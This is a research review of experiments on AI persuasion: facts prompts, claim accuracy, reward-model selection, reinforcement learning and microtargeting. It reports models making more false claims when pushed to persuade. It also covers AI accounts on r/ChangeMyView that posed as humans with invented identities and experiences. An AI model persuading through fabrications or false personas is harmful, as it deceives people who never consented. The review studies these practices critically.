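Chen and colleagues provide the best independent check, because their first experiment reused the facts prompt word for word. It did not help. On tuition, the chatbots raised the share of people on their side by 19.6 percentage points with the facts prompt and 21.0 with a plain one. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. Claude, Gemini and Grok did slightly better with the facts prompt, by margins that could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. GPT-5 showed a similar drop in the second experiment.

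Newer models may already provide so many facts that asking for more adds little. Americans may also have already heard most of the facts about the minimum wage. Neither explanation accounts for OpenAI's models getting worse. So there is fairly good evidence that a large supply of claims helps, but telling a model to use facts does not reliably produce that benefit. The evidence is also mostly about political attitudes. In the 2026 petition experiments, facts about the issue were the worst strategy for getting signatures. Claude succeeded at fundraising while giving a different sort of information, about what a gift would achieve. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on six other techniques that its prompt had not asked for, so facts may not be the only reason for the donations.

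### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 50 as accurate. By this lenient standard, 81% of claims were accurate. The share was usually lower where persuasion was higher. With the facts prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% with the facts prompt in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The new post-training that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

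A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among the models that the researchers post-trained identically, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training Llama models to imitate successful dialogues raised the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

Across all the conditions, the researchers found no sign that more inaccurate claims increased persuasion, once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also tested this directly by telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts prompt, a difference that could be chance. This test is less informative because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely changed what participants read.

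The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may eventually run out of reliable ones and fall back on weaker or less accurate material. This explanation is plausible, but the institute says it still needs testing.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that falsehoods have no special persuasive power, because a persuader that runs out of true things to say can apparently continue with false ones and lose little by it.

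Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive AI could be with the best combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, predicting each one without using its result. The actual average effect in those 500 was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people in those 500 who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points.

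The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly different figures in their preprint, 22.1 claims and 29.7%. The average conversation across all conditions contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. A participant in one of the most persuasive conversations read about seven false claims, while a typical participant read about one. Most claims in the most persuasive conversations were still accurate, and these conversations contained over three times as many accurate claims as the typical one.

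### Broad knowledge or a good brief

The general models in these experiments needed broad knowledge because of the test design. In the earlier British experiments, the models had to argue about any of 707 issues without notes. A campaign for free buses has only one issue, so it could write down a few hundred facts about bus fares, traffic and council budgets, check them, and put them all in a small model's prompt. Even the unconstrained AI used only about 37 claims in a conversation, so that would be far more facts than any one voter is likely to read.

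The elite debaters' results give some reason to think a brief could be enough. After eight hours of research on their issues, they still made only about three claims per conversation before coaching, so typing probably held them back more than lack of knowledge did. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers. The constrained AI kept all its knowledge but lost its lead once it could no longer write quickly and at length. A small model with a brief would face neither limit, because it can produce 300 words almost as easily as 50.

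Results from single messages support the same conclusion. In the first of the earlier British experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o, which could not respond to the reader, had about two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation. Anyone could write such a message in advance. GPT-4o's general knowledge was useful for writing it, but a campaign needs that knowledge only once. It could use a frontier model to write the brief and a cheap model for the millions of conversations.

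The remaining third of the effect is harder to get from a brief. Someone might object that free buses would put their brother's taxi firm out of business, or ask what happened when another country tried the policy. A general model may know something relevant that nobody thought to include in the brief. The debaters did as well as the constrained AI with far fewer claims, which suggests that choosing the right fact for the moment matters a lot. A small model could be bad at this even with every fact it needs in its prompt. It might also stray from the brief and invent things. In the earlier British experiments, roughly 30% of the claims made by the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama were inaccurate.

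None of these studies compared a model given documents on its issue with the same model without them. The most useful experiment would test a small and a large model on the same issues, each with and without the documents, while keeping message length and writing speed the same. If small models are less persuasive mainly because they have less information, the documents should close most of the gap. If the gap stays the same size, the large model's advantage lies in how it uses facts, and a campaign can't make up for that by giving a small model more research.

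A useful fifth persuader would be the large model instructed to use only the facts in the brief. Comparing it with the unrestricted large model would show what broad knowledge adds when conversational skill stays the same. The researchers should also record every objection the brief doesn't cover, because broad knowledge ought to matter most in those conversations. The issues should include obscure ones, on which a small model can supply almost no information unaided, as well as familiar ones such as the minimum wage.

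The answer could easily differ outside politics. A loan or a food supplement has a limited number of relevant facts, so a brief might cover nearly everything a customer asks. Save the Children is a similarly narrow subject, and the fundraising experiment would be easy to repeat with a small model and a few pages about the charity's work.

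## Training a small model to persuade

A good brief gives a small model more material, but doesn't change how it argues. Persuasion post-training explicitly aims to make a model more persuasive by improving how it argues. In the British experiments, how well this worked depended heavily on the training method.

### How persuasion training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate conversations or texts that changed people's minds. It picks up their style, length and usual arguments. However, it sees only successes, so it can't learn what separated them from the failures. Some of the successes are also due to luck. If the free-bus campaign keeps only the chats after which voters moved 20 points, some will contain excellent arguments and others will involve voters who were easy to convince, and the model will copy both.

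A reward model picks the best of several drafts at each turn. It learns from failed attempts at persuasion as well as successful ones, because it trains on conversations paired with how much each listener's opinion changed. It can be used without changing the persuader.

Selection helps more when the drafts differ more in persuasiveness and when the scores track real persuasion more closely. Suppose the true effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and their correlation with the reward model's scores is r. Picking the best-scoring of 12 drafts then gains about 1.63 × r × σ over picking one at random. With 20 drafts the multiplier is 1.87, so extra drafts soon add little. If all the drafts are equally persuasive, σ is zero and selection gains nothing, even with a perfect reward model.

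Preference optimisation also learns from comparisons, but it changes the model that writes the arguments. It trains the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which changed readers' views more than the other. The model becomes more likely to write the more persuasive argument and less likely to write the other. After training, it writes a single reply, which doesn't need to be scored.

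In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and gets a score for the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Over many rounds, the model can find approaches that no example contained. This takes a very large number of scored conversations, so the listener is often another AI model.

### The small Llama and GPT-4o

Hackenburg and colleagues tested imitation and reward-model selection in their second experiment, which had 27,605 participants. They used two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, and tested each with neither method, imitation alone, selection alone, and both. They also added selection to finished models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in this experiment and the next.

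| Method | Applied to | Change in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Two Llama models | +0.26 |
| Reward-model selection | Two Llama models | +2.32 |
| Reward-model selection | Finished models, second experiment | −0.08 |
| Reward-model selection | Finished models, third experiment | +0.80 |
| Reward-model selection | Finished models, both experiments | +0.63 |

The gain from imitation could easily be due to chance. Selection clearly worked on the Llamas, and adding imitation to it made no detectable difference. The small Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o or slightly ahead. Getting the same gain from scale alone would take over 40 times the compute. Selection also lowered the share of the Llamas' claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points.

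The finished models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' post-training makes these models answer more consistently, so the reward model chooses among less varied drafts, which means a small σ in the formula above. The reward model had 20 drafts per turn in the third experiment and 12 in the second, but this should have increased the gain by only about 15%, too little to explain the change from −0.08 to +0.80. That change may also be due to chance.

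The researchers think selection could achieve more than this. Their reward model only compared drafts from the same prompt, so it could pick the best story or the best list of facts but couldn't choose between a story and a list. Comparing drafts across prompts would give it more variety to choose from. Their view seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

### What the small model needed

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg says that "very small, widely-available models can be fine-tuned" to match massive proprietary systems. Fine-tuning normally means changing a model's weights, and in that sense the statement is misleading. The small Llama hardly improved when the researchers fine-tuned it for persuasion by imitation. It improved when they used a fine-tuned GPT-4o as a reward model to choose its replies.

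The complete system was therefore not small. It also depended on a large developer, because the researchers had trained the reward model through OpenAI's service. A campaign with this setup could run the Llama model on its own laptop, but OpenAI could still close the account it used for scoring.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people with limited computing resources could use these techniques to get around the safeguards on proprietary models. Doing so would require a reward model that runs on their own hardware, which the study didn't include. A smaller reward model might be good enough, since ranking a dozen replies is probably easier than writing the best one, but it might also lose much of the benefit. The 2.32 points are good evidence about selection by a large model, but only suggestive about a system in which every model is small.

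Training the reward model also took 56,283 conversations. At nine minutes each, they come to about 8,400 hours. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, the participants' time would cost roughly $170,000, which a national campaign could afford but most individuals could not.

The small Llama matched an old version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's March 2025 version, which was already available when the experiments ended in May, was nearly 3 points more persuasive than the Llama with its reward model. The result therefore shows only that a small model with a good reward model can catch up with a frontier model from several months earlier.

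### Imitation in written arguments

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got almost the opposite result about imitation. They recruited 835 US adults through Prolific and had each read ten short texts, one on each of ten issues, including statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, the size of the Supreme Court, and whether to keep the penny. People rated their agreement before and after each text. The texts came from one of five sources, assigned at random, and all the AI models received the reader's age, politics and personal values.

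| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| One-sentence statement of the claim | 0.056 |
| Small Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same, plus imitation of persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, plus imitation and preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitation increased the persuasive effect of the small Llama, which had 8 billion parameters, by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The benefit of imitation came mostly from people with low initial agreement, for whom it added 0.146 to the change in agreement. It added 0.019 for people with high initial agreement, perhaps because they had little room to agree more.

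In the table, a small model with special training beats GPT-4 by a wide margin, but the GPT-4 result is hard to believe. In the 2024 experiment on single messages, an average model moved people by nearly 6 points out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo was among the best. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that a general model needs personalisation or careful prompting to persuade, but their GPT-4 had a persuasive prompt and the readers' personal details. They acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the benefit of personalisation that others had found.

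The control group may be part of the problem. Its "neutral" texts were sentences such as "The penny should stay in circulation", which take a side without giving reasons. Readers who saw one and then rated the same claim again may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. There was also no group that read nothing, so there is no way to tell how much of any change came from rating the claim twice.

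The study's follow-up analysis adds to the doubt. It lets each source's effect vary with people's initial opinions, and puts GPT-4 ahead of the control texts by 0.10 to 0.15 at low, middling and high initial agreement. But the average changes for the two groups were almost identical, so the two sets of figures can't both be right. The comparison between the Llama with and without imitation doesn't have this problem and is more useful. It still comes from a single study that the researchers didn't preregister, with opinions measured only straight after reading.

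### Why the two studies disagree

Dalmiere and colleagues say that their finding fits earlier evidence for targeted supervised training, but it doesn't fit the British experiments, in which imitation was the method that failed. The results probably differ because the two teams started with very different models. Hackenburg and colleagues began with Llamas that had been trained to hold ordinary conversations and could already shift people's views by several points. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a Llama that had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website. That model had much more to gain from good arguments, and some of its improvement may have come from undoing damage from the conspiracy training.

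The training material also differed. In the British experiments, models imitated whole dialogues between an AI and a participant. Whether a reply persuades depends on what the other person said, so copying it may not help with somebody else. Dalmiere and colleagues used self-contained arguments for particular claims, the same kind of text their model had to produce in the experiment. Imitation may well be more useful for writing leaflets than for holding conversations.

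The studies' findings about learning from comparisons don't conflict, because the studies tested different methods. The preference optimisation used pairs of arguments from the same small collection that the model had already imitated, so the model had little new to learn. The British reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations and was also used during the experiment to judge each reply in light of what the participant had just said. The failure of preference optimisation is therefore weak evidence about reward models.

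It's also not very certain that preference optimisation failed. With about 175 people in each group, the data are compatible with a further gain of up to about 0.06, not far below the 0.076 that imitation added. Dalmiere and colleagues note that they haven't shown the two versions to be equally persuasive.

The effect of 0.30 standard deviations also can't be compared directly with the British 0.26 points, so the two figures don't show that imitation works far better in writing. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's changes over ten issues before calculating the standard deviation. Averaging removes a lot of variation, which makes the standard deviation smaller and the effect look larger. For conversation, the British evidence deserves much more weight because it is far larger and was preregistered.

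### Learning from what people like online

Both studies relied on people who had rated their opinions for researchers. Ordinary online behaviour is a cheaper source of examples but a less direct measure of persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Singh and others that found 1.57 million pairs of promotional tweets. The tweets in each pair were similar in meaning and came from the same author at about the same time, but one had far more likes. A small model learned from explanations of these differences, and Dalmiere and colleagues report that it surpassed models such as GPT-4 at making a text more persuasive. But people often like what they already agree with, so this doesn't show that the model would change anyone's mind.

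The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView offers a better signal. Its almost 4 million members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post there between November 2024 and March 2025, and reported results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

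The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama, and the models received only the post. Community-tuned replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained to imitate comments with deltas. Personalised replies came from the same mixture as the generic ones, but the models also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. In every case the system wrote 16 candidates, and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament.

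Generic replies earned a delta 17% of the time (95% interval 12% to 23%), personalised replies 18%, and community-tuned replies 9% (5% to 14%). Human commenters earned one about 3% of the time, although this comparison wasn't randomised. The community-tuned model therefore succeeded about half as often as the general models. The tuned model was itself large, so this result is evidence about narrow purpose rather than small size.

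The cause could be the training or the choice of models. If Claude was the best persuader of the three, the generic replies had an advantage unrelated to imitation. But imitation could plausibly make an AI less persuasive, because people wrote most of the forum's successful comments, and an AI that learns to write like them may lose some of what makes it more persuasive than they are. In the contest with elite debaters, AI lost its lead when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a human.

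The counts are also small. The results cover 478 posts, so if the three groups were about equal in size, generic replies earned roughly 27 deltas and community-tuned replies roughly 14. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but dropped more than half because the posts later disappeared. If people were more likely to delete a post after one kind of reply than another, random assignment would no longer make the groups comparable.

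None of the people who received these replies had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum bans AI-generated comments. In a statement that the blogger Willison quotes, the researchers apologised for breaking that rule but said the study was too important not to do. The moderators replied that it was unnecessary to experiment on people without their consent. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish, so the success rates have not passed peer review.

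In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed 1,532 of the AI comments that the moderators had released. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma, in 43% of them, and appealed to personal experience, which it cannot have had, in 65%. Posters may have given some of the deltas because they believed they were hearing from a trauma counsellor or an immigrant, so the success rates may reflect false credentials as well as arguments. The released comments aren't labelled by kind of reply, so nobody can check whether the community-tuned model made false claims more or less often than the others.

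### Reinforcement learning with simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning could avoid the need for a large reward model during conversations, because the persuader's own weights would store what it learned. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used it to train a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. During training, the listener was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which rated its position on a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

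The approach draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which a persuader influences a rational listener only by deciding what information to reveal. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that free buses would pay for themselves, and will support the plan only if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. If she learns nothing, she opposes it. If the campaign promises to publish a perfectly accurate study, it has a 30% chance of winning her over.

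The campaign can do better with a lenient study, one that always gives a good verdict if the buses would pay for themselves and gives one three times out of seven if they wouldn't. The probability of a good verdict is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60%, and half of all good verdicts are correct. Even though the voter knows how lenient the study is, a good verdict raises her estimate to 50%, which is just enough to win her support. This doubles the campaign's chance of winning her over, to 60%. Partial information can therefore persuade better than either silence or full disclosure.

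The training was cruder than the theory, because the persuader's reward depended only on how far the listener's position moved and did not discourage false claims. Cheng and You tested the trained model in three-round conversations with the same listener and with two others that were not used in training. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model and the most persuasive of the general-purpose models in their comparison.

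| Simulated listener | Small Llama before training | Small Llama after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

The figures are average movements on the 7-point scale from one of two training algorithms, which gave similar results. Training helped with all three listeners, so the gains didn't depend only on a weakness in the one used for practice. With the Llama listener, the small model scored nearly as high as an 8-billion-parameter model without this training (0.42), but well below GPT-4o (0.62).

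The choice of listener mattered more than the training did. The untrained small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. The trained model achieved over 90% of DeepSeek-R1's effect with Mistral as the listener, but only 30% with Llama. A test on Mistral alone might have suggested that a tiny model had almost matched a frontier one. Researchers can't tell how close the small model came until they know which of these listeners behaves most like a person.

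The study never measured whether the trained model could change people's minds. Cheng and You asked 45 participants to read 149 transcripts and judge whether the simulated listener had changed its position sensibly, and the participants found that it generally had. The persuader in those transcripts was DeepSeek-R1, not the trained model.

Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to even smaller models for charity appeals. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2022 system by Mishra and others in which no model had more than 500 million parameters. Its reward combined persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and lack of repetition. Dalmiere and colleagues credit the system with a donation rate of 67%, but they don't say whether the donors were people or simulations, or how many would have donated anyway, so the figure doesn't show how persuasive the system was.

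If training rewards only the final outcome, it can't separate the replies that helped from those that didn't. A persuader might open with a fact that wins the listener over and then nearly lose them with a clumsy joke, and training would reinforce both. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) addresses this by adding a reward based on the listener's beliefs during the conversation. The persuader is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the comparison includes much newer general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The listener and the judge in training are also AI models, each a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, so even a clear win over GPT-5.6 Luna in this setting would be weaker evidence about voters than the British result, in which the small Llama had to persuade people.

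## Fitting the message to the person

Besides training a model to argue better with everyone, a campaign could use what it knows about each voter to tailor its messages. If tailoring worked well, a small system with good data about voters might persuade better than a much larger one without any.

"Microtargeting" covers three uses of personal data. A campaign can choose whom to contact, for example by texting only undecided voters. It can choose among prewritten messages, sending one leaflet to drivers and another to everyone else. Or it can write a new message for each person, which used to be expensive and now costs almost nothing. Only this last use is personalisation; the first two are kinds of targeting and don't need a language model.

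### When matching pays

Choosing whom to contact pays off if some people are easier to persuade than others. Matching messages to people pays off only if different people respond best to different messages, which is a stricter condition. If τ(i, m) is the effect of message m on person i, the most that a campaign can gain by matching is

gain = average over people of [highest τ(i, m) for that person] − highest of [average over people of τ(i, m)]

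The first term is the average effect when everyone gets the message that works best on them. The second is the effect of sending everyone the single message that works best overall.

Suppose half the voters drive and the free-bus campaign has two leaflets, one about saving money on fares and one about lighter traffic. The table shows the effect of each leaflet in points, first for a town where drivers and non-drivers respond to different arguments and then for a town where they respond to the same argument.

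| Town and group | Fares leaflet | Traffic leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Different arguments work: drivers | 2 | 10 |
| Different arguments work: non-drivers | 10 | 2 |
| Same argument works: drivers | 3 | 5 |
| Same argument works: non-drivers | 7 | 9 |

If different arguments work on drivers and non-drivers, sending everyone the same leaflet has an average effect of 6 points, whichever leaflet it is, and matching raises this to 10, a gain of 4. If the same argument works on both groups, everyone should get the traffic leaflet, and the average effect is 7 points with or without matching, even though non-drivers are much easier to persuade. But if the campaign can afford to print leaflets for only half the town, it should send them to the non-drivers and get 9 points per leaflet instead of 7. Knowing who drives can therefore help the campaign choose its audience even when it doesn't help choose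 the message.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the campaign knows what works on whom. In the town where different arguments work, suppose the campaign is right 75% of the time when it guesses whether someone drives. Its average effect is then 8 points, and it loses half the gain. In the other town, the campaign loses 2 points on each voter who gets the fares leaflet because it seemed to suit them.

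There is some reason to think real voters resemble the second town. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, notes that political scientists consistently find that political adverts have small, uniform effects. But most studies report averages, which can hide large differences between people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this objection to research on social media, and cites a large field experiment in which a campaign had no average effect on turnout but seemed to affect particular subgroups. These findings need to be replicated, because researchers who examine enough subgroups will find some differences by chance.

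### Choosing among ready messages

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested matching in almost exactly the form the formula describes. Several of them later worked on the British chatbot experiments. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed more than 23,000 people various video adverts for one of two policies, a US immigration bill and a universal basic income. They used the responses to train a statistical model to predict which advert would work best on whom. Then they randomly assigned over 5,000 new people to see the advert that had done best overall, an advert picked at random, one picked by the model, or only basic information about the policy.

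The matched adverts were about 70% more effective than the best single advert. For example, if the best single advert moved people 3 points, the matched ones would move them about 5. This is the most demanding comparison in any of these studies, because many campaigns never find out which of their messages is best. The model achieved the whole gain using one fact about each person, such as their party, and using up to four facts did not increase it.

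The gain varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Achieving it also required data from thousands of people who had watched the adverts and reported their opinions. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a shop can see whether somebody bought its product, while a campaign rarely learns whether an advert changed a vote. So although a system that picks adverts can be tiny, it needs data that are hard to get in politics.

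An experiment on light bulbs suggests that more personal data can make matched messages more effective when people are shopping. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* compares messages matched to each consumer with the best single message for getting people to choose efficient bulbs, which was about energy independence. Matching lowered the average energy intensity of the chosen bulbs from 1.88 to 1.84 when it used twenty facts about each person, but only from 1.87 to 1.86 when it used ten. An improvement of 0.01 can mean over 0.5% less energy. People may differ more in their reasons for buying a light bulb than in their reasons for supporting a policy, but one experiment on each isn't enough to tell.

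### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known evidence for matching comes from Sandra Matz and colleagues, who reported in 2017 on Facebook campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. They matched adverts to users' extraversion or openness to new experiences, which they inferred from pages the users had liked. Matched adverts led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or impersonal ones.

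Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook had not randomly assigned people to adverts. An advertiser can tell the platform to show two adverts to extraverts, but the platform then decides which extraverts see each one, and it favours people who seem likely to respond. An advert that reached keener shoppers would sell more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithms were very unlikely to explain their results. The algorithms could create a false benefit from matching only by showing the extraverted advert to the keener shoppers among extraverts and the introverted advert to the keener shoppers among introverts. That is unlikely to happen by chance, but an algorithm that learns who responds to what might do something like it. The study is good evidence that matched campaigns sell more on Facebook, but weaker evidence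 that the matched wording is the reason.

Later studies used language models to write the adverts. Matz and colleagues (2024) found in four studies that messages from ChatGPT worked better when they suited the reader's psychological profile. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found in four studies that people rated political adverts as slightly more persuasive when the adverts suited their personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tried to remove this advantage with pop-up warnings, but the tailored adverts still did better in three studies.

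Results were less consistent in a newer study, *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). It used GPT-3.5 to write one-line adverts for an invented phone, aimed at people high in either openness or neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Each of 400 people saw one of these adverts or a human-written equivalent. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's "openness" advert an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else. Matching didn't help with the "neuroticism" advert. The people it was aimed at were, if anything, less inclined to buy the phone than everyone else (3.77 against 4.15), though this difference could be due to chance.

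Even the result for openness may have nothing to do with matching. The researchers could randomly assign adverts but not personalities, so they were comparing different kinds of people who had read the same advert. People who are open to new experiences may be keener on new phones. The experiment didn't include an impersonal advert, which could have tested this.

In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues dropped personalisation, used newer models, including GPT-5, and added AI-generated pictures. They asked 800 people to choose between an AI advert and a human one, both built on the same general principle, such as expert authority or scarcity. People chose the AI advert 59.1% of the time. In the first experiment, the two personalised AI adverts had together received 51.1% of choices. Because all three changes were made at once, the difference doesn't show that AI is better at general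 persuasion than at personalisation.

### Messages written for one person

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested personalised writing more directly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. It received between one and nine of these facts for some people, and incorrect facts or none for others. A control group read no message.

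Messages personalised with correct facts moved people 4.83 points on average, compared with 6.20 for generic messages. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that personalisation helped. Using more facts made no detectable difference, with each extra fact adding an estimated 0.13 points. Messages written for the wrong kind of person moved people 3.12 points, significantly less than the generic ones.

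On support for NATO, the generic message had an effect of 8.37 points, compared with 5.62 for messages personalised with correct facts about the reader and 0.96 for those personalised with incorrect facts. Comparing only the two personalised versions could make personalisation look useful, because correct facts did much better than incorrect ones.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may appeal to everyone. GPT-4 may be wrong about what groups such as older religious Democrats believe. Or it may know a group's average view but treat every member as a stereotype, which could put people off.

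*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two studies of controversial issues in the United States. One study was about school curriculums, and the AI always argued against the participant's own view, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). Some people read a single generic paragraph, some read a message customised for them, and others interacted with the AI. All the approaches were about equally persuasive.

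The most precise estimate comes from the British experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues personalised conversations in three ways. They put each participant's initial rating and written explanation of it into the prompt. They trained models to imitate successful dialogues paired with this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age and party. They also gave all this information to a reward model that chose the replies. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

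Going by the trend across all 17 models in those experiments, less than doubling the training compute would add as much persuasiveness as personalisation did. The small Llama, without persuasion training, was over 3 points behind GPT-4o, and the 0.43 points from personalisation would close about an eighth of that gap. Personal data of this kind therefore can't make up for a small model's weaknesses. Adapting to a listener may still help. Even the models without personal data could read and respond to what people typed, so the experiments measured only the gain from knowing a few things in advance, much of which people may well tell the model anyway.

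### GPT-4 against human debaters

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the study people most often cite in favour of personalisation, seems to contradict all this. In the study, 900 people debated subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, each arguing an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

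Debaters had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side when the opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human without it. If we compare one debate of each kind and ignore ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by only 21.9%, which could be due to chance. Human opponents did slightly worse with personal data than without it, though this could also be due to chance.

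The 81.2% reflects two changes, replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. Many readers took it as the benefit of personalisation. Dalmiere and colleagues, for instance, describe it as a gain over a persuader without personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data gives the benefit of the data alone. The ratio of the two odds is 1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.49, so the data raised the odds by about 49%.

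Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this smaller difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but that was a calculation error. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gave a corrected p-value of 0.07 and an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The researchers now say that the comparison can't establish whether personalisation helps. GPT-4's advantage over humans still stands, but they urge caution in attributing it to personalisation.

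The debate format also makes the results hard to apply elsewhere. In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move further towards their assigned side, presumably because they had just spent ten minutes defending it. GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded partly by preventing people from convincing themselves. The researchers found no clear difference in style between GPT-4's replies with and without personal data. They had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had little room to tailor its replies.

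### Why the results differ

Studies that seem to disagree about personalisation often compare it with different things.

| Study | Personalised or matched messages compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Human opponent without personal data | Odds 81.2% higher |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | GPT-4 without personal data | Odds 48.7% higher, could be chance |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 message for the wrong kind of person | +1.7 points, could be chance |
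| Hackenburg and Margetts | Generic GPT-4 message | −1.4 points, could be chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Same conversation without personal data | +0.43 points |
| Tappin and colleagues, as told by MIT News | Best of many tested adverts | About 70% larger effect |

Personalisation looks more effective when compared with a human persuader or a message meant for somebody else than when compared with a good generic message from the same AI. The exception is Tappin's study, which tested choosing among adverts whose effects the researchers had already measured. GPT-4 had to predict what would work on a 50-year-old Republican without such data, while Tappin's model used data on how Republicans had responded. Having that data probably matters more than being able to write a message for each person. But the British researchers gave a language model roughly the same sort of evidence, through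 their personalised reward model, and still gained less than a point.

Sample sizes explain much of the remaining disagreement. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in which GPT-4 used personal data. Their interval for the benefit of using that data includes zero, tiny gains like the one in the British experiments, and a doubling of the odds. So the studies don't really conflict, but the British one is far more precise. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, show how a modest benefit can appear in one experiment and not in a similar one. About 650 people in either of two studies read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some suited a different sort of person, and some were generic.

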